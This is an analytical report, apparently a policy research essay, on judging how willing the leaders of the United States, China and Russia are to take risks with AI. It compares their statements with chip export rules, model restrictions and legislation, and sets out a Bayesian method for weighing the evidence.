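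Officials gain nothing by looking confused about their own president's wishes, so that part of the account is fairly reliable. It suggests that many of the people preparing the order did not know what Trump would object to, which is another reason not to treat a staff draft as a record of his opinions. His phone calls with Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks before the cancellation would be far better evidence, but the published versions come from people with a stake in the outcome. A friend of the AI companies might exaggerate Trump's enthusiasm or his own influence.

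None of these accounts shows a leader hearing an estimate of the danger and saying whether the benefit is worth it, which would be the most informative kind of remark.

### Which archives could settle it

The best evidence would be a recording, or a note made at the time, of a meeting where advisers gave a leader odds of catastrophe and a choice between speed and safety. Several such records from one leader could also show whether the leader kept demanding the same chance of success as the estimates changed. The most useful records would be files on the cancelled signing for Trump, minutes of discussions about the AI Security Institute's letter for Burnham, and a full record of what the Politburo said after the April 2025 lecture for Xi.

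In the United States, the Presidential Records Act generally lets the public request a president's records five years after he leaves office, though he can restrict some categories for up to 12 years and secret material can stay closed for longer. If that timetable holds, the dates are as follows:

| Records | Requests possible from | President's restrictions end by |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term, including the 2019 order | January 2026 | January 2033 |
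| Biden's term, including the 2023 order | January 2030 | January 2037 |
| Trump's second term, if it ends on schedule | January 2034 | January 2041 |

Researchers can therefore already ask for papers on Trump's 2019 order, which might show whether he changed the draft. They are less likely to find a recording, because few Western leaders are known to have taped their conversations since the Watergate scandal, when Nixon's tapes helped to end his presidency.

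British government files normally open after 20 years, so Sunak's papers on the 2023 summit should appear in about 2044 and Burnham's papers on his November warning in about 2047. Officials can withhold material that affects national security, and this may include the most interesting estimates of danger. China and Russia have no dependable timetable for opening their leaders' recent papers.

Archives sometimes open earlier than leaders intend. Johnson wanted his tapes to stay closed for 50 years after his death, until 2023 (*Preface, The Presidential Recordings of Lyndon B. Johnson*, University of Virginia Press). But after long deliberations, his presidential library began releasing them in 1993, and it finished releasing the telephone calls in December 2008 (*The Presidential Recordings of Lyndon B. Johnson*, University of Virginia Press).

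## Comparing words with spending, regulation and exports

Most private papers on AI will stay closed until the 2030s or later, but governments announce budgets, rules and export decisions as they make them. If leaders mean what they say and can act on it, their states' behaviour should eventually change. But a state can do less than its leader promised, as Russia has, or more than its leader seemed to want. In June 2026, for example, officials serving a president who opposed regulation forced an American company to withdraw its two best AI models.

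### Turning a statement into a prediction

A large government does so many things that an observer can always find one that fits a speech. It is safer to write down which actions the speech would lead one to expect before looking at what the government did.

In a study-session speech in April 2025, for example, Xi told officials to "hasten to formulate and improve" laws on AI, according to the readout. If the leadership meant this, a draft AI law should reach China's legislature. China's Data Security Law took about a year from first draft to adoption, so it is fair to expect at least a draft by the end of 2026. This would be easy to check, because the legislature normally publishes drafts for comment. Ministries and legislators write Chinese laws, but they would be unlikely to delay one that the party leadership urgently wanted.

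A useful prediction is one that would probably fail if the leader did not mean what he said. "Russia will spend more on AI" is useless because almost every government was doing that in 2025, but "Russia will cut something else to pay for AI" is much better. The prediction's deadline also has to suit the action, since an export order can take effect the evening it arrives, while a data centre takes a year or more to build.

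### Why a state falls short of its leader's words

The prediction can fail for reasons other than insincerity, and each cause tends to leave different evidence. If money is short, the promised programme exists but stays small, and the leader's other projects suffer too. If opponents block the leader, there is a record of failed attempts, such as the proposal to limit state AI laws that the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. If sanctions are the cause, the government has the money but most suppliers won't sell to it, so it turns to smugglers and inferior substitutes.

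Insincerity is the best explanation when a leader neglects even easy steps within their power. For example, a president can appoint a capable person to run AI policy even without being able to buy chips.

### Russia: sovereignty on borrowed weights

Putin told the AI Journey conference in November 2025 that relying on foreign models threatened Russia's sovereignty. *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), by the law firm KKMP, summarises the orders he gave there. He told the government and his own staff to set up a headquarters for the AI industry, because the existing centre, under the digital ministry, lacked the administrative resources to manage it. Ministries had to report in March 2026 on their use of AI. By 2030 he wants all key industries to have AI products and AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles (about $135 billion at the time) to the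 economy.

These targets are dated and measurable, but they cover only how widely Russians use AI, so Russia could meet all of them with Chinese models. An observer needs to know whose chips and models Russia uses to test the talk of sovereignty, and how good they are to test the older talk of leadership.

Russia is far behind in computing power. In 2025 the fastest Russian machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers was still Chervonenkis, which the technology company Yandex built in 2021 with 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. By comparison, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Washington was willing to let a single Chinese company buy up to 75,000 H200s, a much faster Nvidia chip. The list may overstate the gap, because owners choose whether to submit their machines and Russians have had reasons not to since 2022.

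Russia also lacks the money to match American investment in AI. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in the United States at $109 billion in 2024, excluding what the big technology companies spend on their own data centres. Sber, the bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, made a total profit of about $17 billion that year. Even if it had invested all of that in AI, the amount would have been less than a sixth of the American figure.

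Russian models have stayed well behind the best American and Chinese ones, and some are only partly Russian. Yandex acknowledged in 2025 that it had started training one of its main models from the weights of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sber did better on sovereignty that November, when it published a very large model which it said it had trained from scratch.

Sanctions explain much of this. Western governments cut off sales of advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and renting them abroad is becoming harder too. A new American rule on overseas data centres covers those that serve Russian as well as Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The war also takes money and skilled people that could have gone to AI.

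But Putin chose the war, and if he had believed in 2017 that AI would decide who ruled the world, he might have hesitated to do something likely to cut Russia off from chips, although few people in 2022 foresaw how severe the restrictions would be. He could also have created a strong headquarters years earlier for almost no money. Russia did adopt a national AI strategy in 2019, so he had not forgotten the subject. Most likely, he wanted Russia to be strong in AI but wanted other things more. His attitude to risk does not explain the shortage of chips, since a bold leader and a timid one would both have lacked them.

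### China: independence before speed

Xi called for self-reliance in chips, according to the readout of April 2025. If the Chinese state acted on this, it would favour its own chips even when better foreign ones were on offer. The Trump administration twice made better chips available, and China still favoured its own.

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip weaker than the H200, and in July it lifted the ban. Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators then asked Nvidia whether the H20 had security "backdoors" and cautioned Chinese firms against buying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent in 2022 to almost zero.

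Washington later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the better H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. By July 2026 very few had arrived, according to an American trade official, and Stan reports that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September.

By keeping the chips out, China accepted slower progress in order to depend less on a supplier that had changed its rules twice in four months. A risk-averse leader would make that choice, but so would a risk-neutral leader who thought another ban was likely. China may also have refused the chips as a bargaining tactic to get Nvidia's best ones. There is no record of who made the decision, so it is better evidence of the leadership's attitude to risk than of Xi's.

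China's actions match Xi's words less closely on safety. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, and companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 added an article on AI. Most of these rules concern content, data and labelling. Loss of human control, the danger Xi named in Shanghai, appears in a safety framework that China published in September 2025, but the framework is voluntary.

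China's general AI law has moved slowly. The cabinet listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan, which appeared only weeks after Xi had told officials to move faster. On 3 November 2026, the Chinese news site ifeng reported, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That the agency was still promising to speed up eighteen months after Xi's instruction suggests that the law was some way off.

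A lack of money or chips can't explain this delay, because a law needs little money and no chips. Officials may prefer narrow rules that they can revise quickly as the technology changes. They may also have worried that a general law would hold companies back. Xi avoids choosing between speed and safety in his speeches, but the delay hints that speed took priority when the two conflicted. The evidence for this will be much stronger if no draft has appeared by the end of 2027.

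Meanwhile China's government has funded AI growth and set targets for it. In January 2025 it set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for AI companies. The cabinet's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Testing the government's statements about safety in the same way would require knowing what share of public AI money goes to safety research, as Britain's budget shows for its AI Security Institute.

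### The United States: hands off, until June

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration stopped an American company from releasing a model, although its statements against regulation had suggested it would not. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made testing voluntary.

That week Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model that only selected customers could use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everybody.

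The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic was defending its product, but it still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

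The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and released the model broadly on 9 July. By the broad release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the administration was "rethinking its previous hands-off approach".

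*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, finds a "stark contradiction" between these actions and the June order's clause on compulsory licensing. The actions contradict the policy more than the clause's text, because the clause did not change existing powers, which already included the Commerce Department's export controls.

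### Fear of the model or a feud with its maker

The models' capabilities may have frightened the officials. A source told Axios that the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because officials wanted stricter control of AI in general.

A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked" and were punishing Anthropic, which had been quarrelling with the administration for almost a year over safeguards on military uses of its models. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against this explanation, because officials had no such quarrel with OpenAI. But they treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before its model came out instead of issuing an order days after the release, so the feud may explain how officials issued the June directive better than why they issued it.

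Trump's own attitude is harder to infer from this. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter to Anthropic, and that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether Trump ordered the letter, approved it or heard about it later. He evidently did not object strongly, since Lutnick stood beside him at a press conference in France the following week.

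The officials restricted who could use the models but did not tell either company to stop building better ones. On 5 June, Trump had signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government that wants more access for its own staff and less for foreigners is trying to control a powerful tool, which it could do whether or not it feared the pace of progress.

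The June directive clashed with another of Trump's policies. In an order of July 2025, he had promised to help other countries adopt American AI, but foreign customers lost access to the two best models overnight. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that the export programme's strategy was evidently "no longer relevant to decision makers".

### Selling chips to a rival

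Trump has said that America will do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", yet he has loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. On 8 December 2025, after weeks of discussion with advisers, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in return for a 25 per cent surcharge (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that, under a rule issued the following January, officials would consider applications case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. Sellers had to show that American buyers had enough chips and send the products to an American laboratory for testing.

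Trump's reasoning narrows the gap between these words and this action. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), he concluded that the sale carried a lower security risk because the Chinese company Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. His officials had considered options ranging from selling no chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei. The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China* reports that Trump also said sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips. He did not approve the sale of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

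Critics in both parties thought he was risking America's lead. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, called it "indisputable" that the decision to sell helped a competitor in the short term. But selling can be the cautious choice for a leader who fears falling behind later.

Suppose a leader is sure that selling will strengthen China's AI, and values that loss at −40. If he refuses, there is a 15 per cent chance that Huawei grows behind the barrier and overtakes Nvidia, which he values at −200, and otherwise he loses nothing. Refusing then has an average value of

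0.15 × (−200) = −30,

so a risk-neutral leader refuses. A risk-averse leader who squares the probability of the better outcome gives it a weight of 0.85², or about 0.72. For him, refusing is worth about

−200 + 200 × 0.72 = −56.

If two leaders have the same beliefs and values but only one dislikes risk, that leader sells advanced chips to a rival, because he prefers a certain loss of 40 to a gamble.

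Trump's argument also implied that Chinese companies would buy H200s instead of Huawei's chips. That had not happened by September 2026, because so few H200s were getting through Chinese customs. Trump may have believed his argument but misjudged how Beijing would respond. He also had other motives, including the surcharge and a fragile trade truce.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres outside China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms abroad, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. On 16 November BIS went further with a rule on remote access.

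According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H200 chips at roughly 15,800 units each. That is about 1 per cent of the number Washington had been willing to let one approved Chinese company buy outright. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers.

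The rule fits the language of a race, though it came late, but it fits badly with Trump's friendliness towards Xi, whom he was about to meet in Shenzhen. The record of who controlled the rule is unusually clear. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A CFR fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

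The bureau may have wanted to avoid the blame or to record a defeat. A week earlier, Bessent had said that Lutnick's department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China. Asked about the dispute on the day of the rule, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it" (ABC News). Judging by this answer, Trump probably did not drive the policy himself. Congress was also pressing for action, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access.

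Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If officials grant most of the applications, the rule will have had much less effect than its text suggests.

### The results side by side

| Statement | Prediction | Action | Gap | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2025: foreign models threaten sovereignty | Russian models on a secure supply of chips | New headquarters; few chips; a leading model built on Chinese weights | Large | Sanctions and the cost of the war |
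| Xi, 2025: self-reliance in chips | China turns down better foreign chips | Regulators discourage the H20; customs blocks the H200 | Almost none | The policy was meant |
| Xi, 2025: hasten AI laws | A draft AI law by the end of 2026 | Narrow binding rules; another promise to speed up | Moderate | Preference for flexible rules; worry about growth |
| Trump, 2025–26: no burdensome regulation | No government block on a new model | Two models withdrawn; GPT-5.6 limited | Large but brief | Officials' alarm at new capabilities |
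| Trump, 2025: "whatever it takes" to lead | No advanced chips for China | H200 sales allowed, Blackwell withheld | Smaller than it looks | A different theory of how to stay ahead |
| Trump, 2026: "whoever wins AI wins" | An end to China's use of rented chips | Remote-access rule of November | Small, but late | Treasury, security staff and Congress |

The only row in which insincerity would be a serious contender is the one on Chinese law, and even there it has rivals.

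### Whose action was it?

An obvious objection to this method is that a state's actions reveal its institutions as much as its leader. The June directive came from Lutnick's department and the November rule from Bessent's. The Washington Times (2025) reported that on the day Trump allowed the H200 sales, his Justice Department announced arrests in a ring that had smuggled the same chips to China. Treating the United States as a single person would make these two actions look like a change of mind within a day.

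The objection is weaker for decisions that the leader visibly made himself. Lutnick said in November 2025 that Trump would make the final decision on chip sales (Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025)). Officials interviewed for The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) complained that cuts to the National Security Council had left policy on Chinese technology to the president's whim. If they were right, the H200 decision is stronger evidence of Trump's attitude to risk than a similar decision would have been of Biden's.

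Actions that a leader takes against his advisers' wishes are the best evidence of his own attitude to risk, because nobody else's preference can explain them. Trump's refusal to sign the testing order in May 2026 nearly qualifies, since his officials had prepared it, but Sacks and several executives were urging him to refuse. The refusal also did not last. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides persuaded him within two weeks that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, and that the text had hardly changed apart from the shorter review period.

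In October 2025, Trump dropped the idea of discussing Blackwell chip sales with Xi after his advisers objected. Sherwood News' *Trump’s deal offering top Nvidia chips to China was nixed* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that he had been ready to discuss the sales when the two met in South Korea. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, all opposed the idea. Mint, which reprinted the report, describes "nearly unified opposition". Anyone who looked only at the outcome would have credited Trump with his advisers' caution. However, the report relies on unnamed officials and reflects well on the advisers who prevailed.

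In both episodes Trump at first leaned towards fewer restrictions, and his aides moved him towards more. The reason he gave in May was protecting America's lead over China, but selling Blackwells, as he had wanted to do in October, would probably have narrowed that lead. Reluctance to restrict American companies fits both positions, and so does a liking for deals. These are preferences about outcomes, which he could hold whatever his attitude to risk.

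## Combining the evidence into a judgement

An observer can estimate the probability that a particular leader is unusually willing to take risks with AI, even though none of the evidence so far settles the question. The observer starts with how common such leaders are, then adjusts for each piece of evidence.

In this report, a leader is "unusually willing" to gamble if he is among the boldest 30 per cent of recent leaders of large countries. The definition is relative because O'Neill's argument allows only comparisons between people. Given the same beliefs about the odds and the same values for the outcomes, the other 70 per cent would insist on a better chance of success before taking the gamble. An observer who knows nothing about a leader should therefore put the chance that he is in the bold group at 30 per cent.

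### From prior odds to a probability

That 30 per cent is the *prior probability*, the estimate before any evidence. Written as odds it is 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the leader is a risk-taker, divided by its probability if he is not. The updated odds are

prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In an illustrative group of 100 leaders, 30 are risk-takers. Of these, 80 per cent (24 leaders) would give a certain kind of bold speech about AI, and so would 60 per cent of the others (42 leaders). Risk-takers therefore make up 24 of the 66 leaders who would give the speech, or about 36 per cent. Such a speech raises the estimated probability that a leader is a risk-taker by only six points, from 30 to about 36 per cent.

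He might also overrule his security advisers to allow the release of a dangerous model, and a minister might resign over it. If 20 per cent of risk-takers would do this and 5 per cent of other leaders would, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds rise from 0.43 to about 1.71, so the probability rises from the same 30 per cent to about 63 per cent. Most risk-takers would not do this, but it is much stronger evidence than the speech because other leaders would do it far less often.

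### Ten speeches from one writing team

The ratios for several speeches can be multiplied together only if the leader decided each time whether to sound bold, regardless of what he had said before. In that case, ten bold speeches, each with a ratio of 1.33, would give a combined ratio of about 17.8 and raise a probability of 30 per cent to 88 per cent.

Speechwriters reuse material the leader has already approved. After the first speech, a risk-taker's team might repeat the theme 95 per cent of the time and another leader's team 93 per cent of the time, so each later speech has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. All ten speeches together have a ratio of about 1.6 and raise the estimate to 41 per cent, with the nine later speeches adding less than the first.

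News reports can depend on one another too. The Hill's *Trump* and The Washington Times (2024) both covered the interview in which Donald Trump called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing there is. The two articles help confirm his wording, but they are evidence of only one remark.

### Statements against interest

A remark is stronger evidence of a leader's attitude to risk when it hurts him or breaks with his party. For example, suppose a president's party opposes rules on AI. If 95 per cent of risk-takers in his position would repeat the party's view, and 85 per cent of the others would too, hearing it from him barely changes the estimated probability that he is a risk-taker. But if only 2 per cent of risk-takers would call for a slowdown, against 10 per cent of the others, hearing him call for one lowers that probability from 30 per cent to about 8.

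Trump came close to making this argument while mocking it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that on 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The rarity of such a request is a reason to take it seriously, though Trump thought it was absurd. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had just written that slower progress would be "well worth this cost" and that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness". Altman was accepting a loss in exchange for less danger, which heads of state almost never do when they talk about AI.

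Altman also asked for international coordination, which would slow his rivals as well, so he was offering to give up less than it seems. A statement against interest mainly shows that the speaker is sincere. If someone sincerely says that catastrophe is likely, an observer learns about their risk perception, and only indirectly about their attitude to risk.

### Where the starting figure comes from

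Research on leaders' lives gives one reason to move the prior away from 30 per cent. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis recorded 45 facts about each of some 2,500 national leaders who held power between 1870 and the early 2000s, such as whether they had lost their parents or fought in combat. According to *Why Leaders Fight*, a University of Virginia article about their book of the same name, the researchers combined these facts into an index of risk acceptance and found that it predicted military behaviour fairly well. Hitler, Mao Zedong, Ayatollah Khomeini and Saddam Hussein all scored in the top 2 per cent.

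During the 2016 election campaign, *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) listed Trump's business experience among the backgrounds that help predict how a candidate will behave in office. But in *L'état, c'est moi*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) acknowledge that their book covers only decisions to threaten or use military force. Anyone who applies their index to AI assumes that a leader who takes military risks will also take risks with technology. An observer who relies on a leader's record in business, elections or diplomacy makes the same kind of assumption.

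### Do risk attitudes carry over?

Psychologists have tested this on ordinary people and found that the link between fields is weak. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 350 measures of risk preference from long-running surveys with hundreds of thousands of respondents. Some measures were people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, some were counts of risky habits such as smoking, and some were choices between gambles. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

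Self-ratings correlated most strongly with one another, at an average of 0.41. The average correlation was 0.21 among measures of habits and 0.20 among gambling tasks. Correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or lower.

If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the boldest 30 per cent on one measure has about a 34 per cent chance of being in the boldest 30 per cent on another when the correlation between them is 0.1, 37 per cent when it is 0.17 and 48 per cent when it is 0.41. The same person can be much bolder in some areas than in others. Trump, for example, borrowed heavily to build casinos but says he has never drunk alcohol.

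Poor reliability, which can hide a real trait, seems to explain little of the disagreement between measures. Gambling tasks are unreliable, but Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the correlations between measures. Whether two measures concerned the same field accounted for 11 per cent, more than any other factor they examined.

A press release from Universität Basel reports evidence, from more than 1,500 people, of a general factor in risk-taking that stays stable over time, somewhat like general intelligence. This gives some support to generalising about a person's attitude to risk. In Pedroni (2017), however, people's apparent risk preferences changed with the method of measurement, partly because they did not decide in the same way each time, and they may have been constructing a preference when asked for one. Even if a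 general tendency exists, it may explain little about any single choice.

If Pedroni is right, a president may have no settled attitude to AI risk until he has to make a decision about it, and the way his advisers present that decision could matter as much as his character. Also, none of these studies tested people making risky decisions on behalf of a whole country. An observer should therefore adjust the estimate by only a few points for a president's record of boldness in another field, and by more only if that field closely resembles AI policy.

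### A worked case: Trump

Trump has made more unscripted remarks on AI than any other leader, and has visibly made some decisions himself. The ratios below are judgements, and another observer could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Ratio | Estimate so far | Reason for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 30% | Follows from the definition |
| Casinos built with borrowed money | 1.3 | 36% | A different field, decades ago |
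| Dismissing the danger and talking of victory | 1.2 | 40% | Mostly claims about odds and stakes |
| Refusing the testing order in May 2026 | 1.5 | 50% | His own decision, but after lobbying |
| Signing a milder order and backing company reviews | 0.8 | 45% | Accepts some checks, none compulsory |
| Taking credit for stopping Anthropic | 0.9 | 42% | Approves of a restriction after the fact |

A correlation of 0.17 would justify a ratio of about 1.4 for the casinos. The table uses 1.3 because Trump built his casinos mainly in the 1980s, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that even repeated scores on the same measure agree less when more years separate them.

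The table's row on dismissing the danger covers at least six statements by Trump between 13 September and 6 November 2026, counted once because he was repeating himself in a single dispute. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax and that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. He was claiming that he could control the danger, so this statement too is about odds. In Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a transcript from 29 September, a reporter asks him what a bad actor could do with the technology, and he begins his answer with the medical advances that a good actor could make. Someone who gives extra weight to good outcomes might answer like that, but so might any politician who wants to avoid the question. The last of the six statements is his post in favour of "super intelligence", which RIA Novosti reported on 6 November.

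The company reviews come from the "morally binding" accord of 29 September. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord includes internal and external reviews of the technology. A bold leader could easily accept reviews that no law enforces, so the ratio is close to 1.

The last row concerns the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models. Whatever part Trump had in it, he boasted in September that his administration had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News. He was arguing that no new rules were necessary, so the boast is weak evidence of caution.

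The result is 42 per cent, which is higher than for an unknown leader but still below even odds. It changes a good deal when the assumptions do:

| Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| The six bold statements count as six separate pieces of evidence | 64% |
| His business record predicts his AI policy as well as one self-rating predicts another (ratio 2.1) | 54% |
| He sincerely thinks the danger is negligible (talk 1.0, refusal 1.1) | 31% |
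| He privately thinks the danger is serious (refusal 3.0) | 59% |
| "Unusually willing" means the boldest 15 per cent, with the same ratios | 23% |

The 64 per cent figure is wrong because it ignores the dependence between the statements. The two rows about Trump's beliefs reflect a real disagreement. If he is certain that AI is safe, he needed no courage to refuse the testing order, and the estimate returns almost to its starting value. If he thinks the danger is serious and refused anyway, he was probably taking a risk that most leaders would decline. So proof that Trump means what he says about the "hoax" would lower the probability that he is a risk-taker.

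### Common errors and their signs

- **Quoting one line.** The sign is that the conclusion changes when the surrounding sentences return. Trump's alarm about AI in the 2024 interview looks milder in The Hill's longer quotation, because he had just used "dangerous" three times about a digital currency.
- **Taking fear for caution.** The observer cites plenty of worry but nothing that the leader gave up because of it. A leader who is afraid of AI and even more afraid of a rival may race faster than a calm one.
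- **Taking optimism for recklessness.** Every quotation turns out to be a forecast. Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, reports Trump's view that AI will bring "more good than bad". A person who hates risk could say the same.
- **Reading national policy as personality.** The argument never mentions a decision that the leader personally made. China's blocking of Nvidia's chips looks cautious, but there is no record of Xi Jinping ordering it.
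- **Fitting the story after the event.** The same facts would have explained the opposite behaviour equally well. The University of Virginia's article quotes Stam on Winston Churchill, who pressed for the disastrous Gallipoli landings of 1915 and, in Stam's view, concluded that they had not been audacious enough. If Churchill had become timid, the same humiliation would have explained that. The article also has him seeing no combat before the First World War, although he rode in a cavalry charge at Omdurman in 1898.

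Stam also warns against assuming that other people share one's own caution. He thinks leaders have made this mistake about dictators, with catastrophic results. In writing about AI, a sign of the mistake is a claim such as "nobody would gamble with that", made without evidence about the leader in question.

The best protection against all of these is to write down each ratio, and the reason for it, before knowing the outcome.

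### Wording the finding

American intelligence agencies have a standard for stating judgements like this one. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, gives each term of probability a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
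| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the illustrative example, the bold speech raised the estimate from 30 to 36 per cent, which is still "unlikely". The costly act raised it to 63 per cent, which is "likely".

The directive separates probability from confidence. Probability is how likely something is to be true, while confidence is how good the grounds for that estimate are, including the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. One can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An observer who gives the same probability for a claim about a leader he has barely studied should have low confidence in it. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. It does not define "high" or "low" confidence, so it is best to give the reasons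 for the confidence level as well.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, has written and edited thousands of assessments and says very few of them used all seven categories. He thinks seven is too many and would prefer four. Trump's 42 per cent supports his objection, because four more points would change the term from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", and nobody can estimate a president's character that precisely. Giving the number and a range beside the term reduces the problem.

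A finding on Trump could read like this:

Trump is unlikely (about 42 per cent) to be among the 30 per cent of leaders most willing to take risks with AI, though he is more likely to be than a leader chosen at random. Reasonable changes in the assumptions move the figure between 31 and 59 per cent. Confidence in this judgement is low because there is no record of Trump weighing an estimate of the danger against a benefit, and because the result depends heavily on whether he believes what he says when he dismisses the danger.

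"Unlikely" here does not mean that Trump is cautious, because many of the other 70 per cent of leaders are of ordinary boldness. The explanation of confidence should also mention smaller gaps in the evidence. Stan, for example, found no official transcript of Trump's UN speech on the day he gave it, and news outlets' versions differed in places. Research on judging an adversary's intent is also thin. The foreword to *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011), a collection of essays for American defence and intelligence officials, criticised the lack of a coherent body of work on the subject.

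Under the directive, analysts should also name events that would change their judgement. It would be informative if Trump held back a leading American model when he expected this to help China and his advisers wanted to release it. If a risk-taker would do that 5 per cent of the time and another leader 20 per cent, the estimated probability that Trump is a risk-taker would fall from 42 per cent to about 15.

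The strongest evidence against the finding would be a reliable record that security officials had given Trump a substantial probability of disaster, and that he had accepted their figure but overruled them and let the release go ahead. With a ratio of 4, this would raise the estimate to about 74 per cent, and "unlikely" would have to become "likely". Another post calling the danger a hoax should hardly change the estimate.
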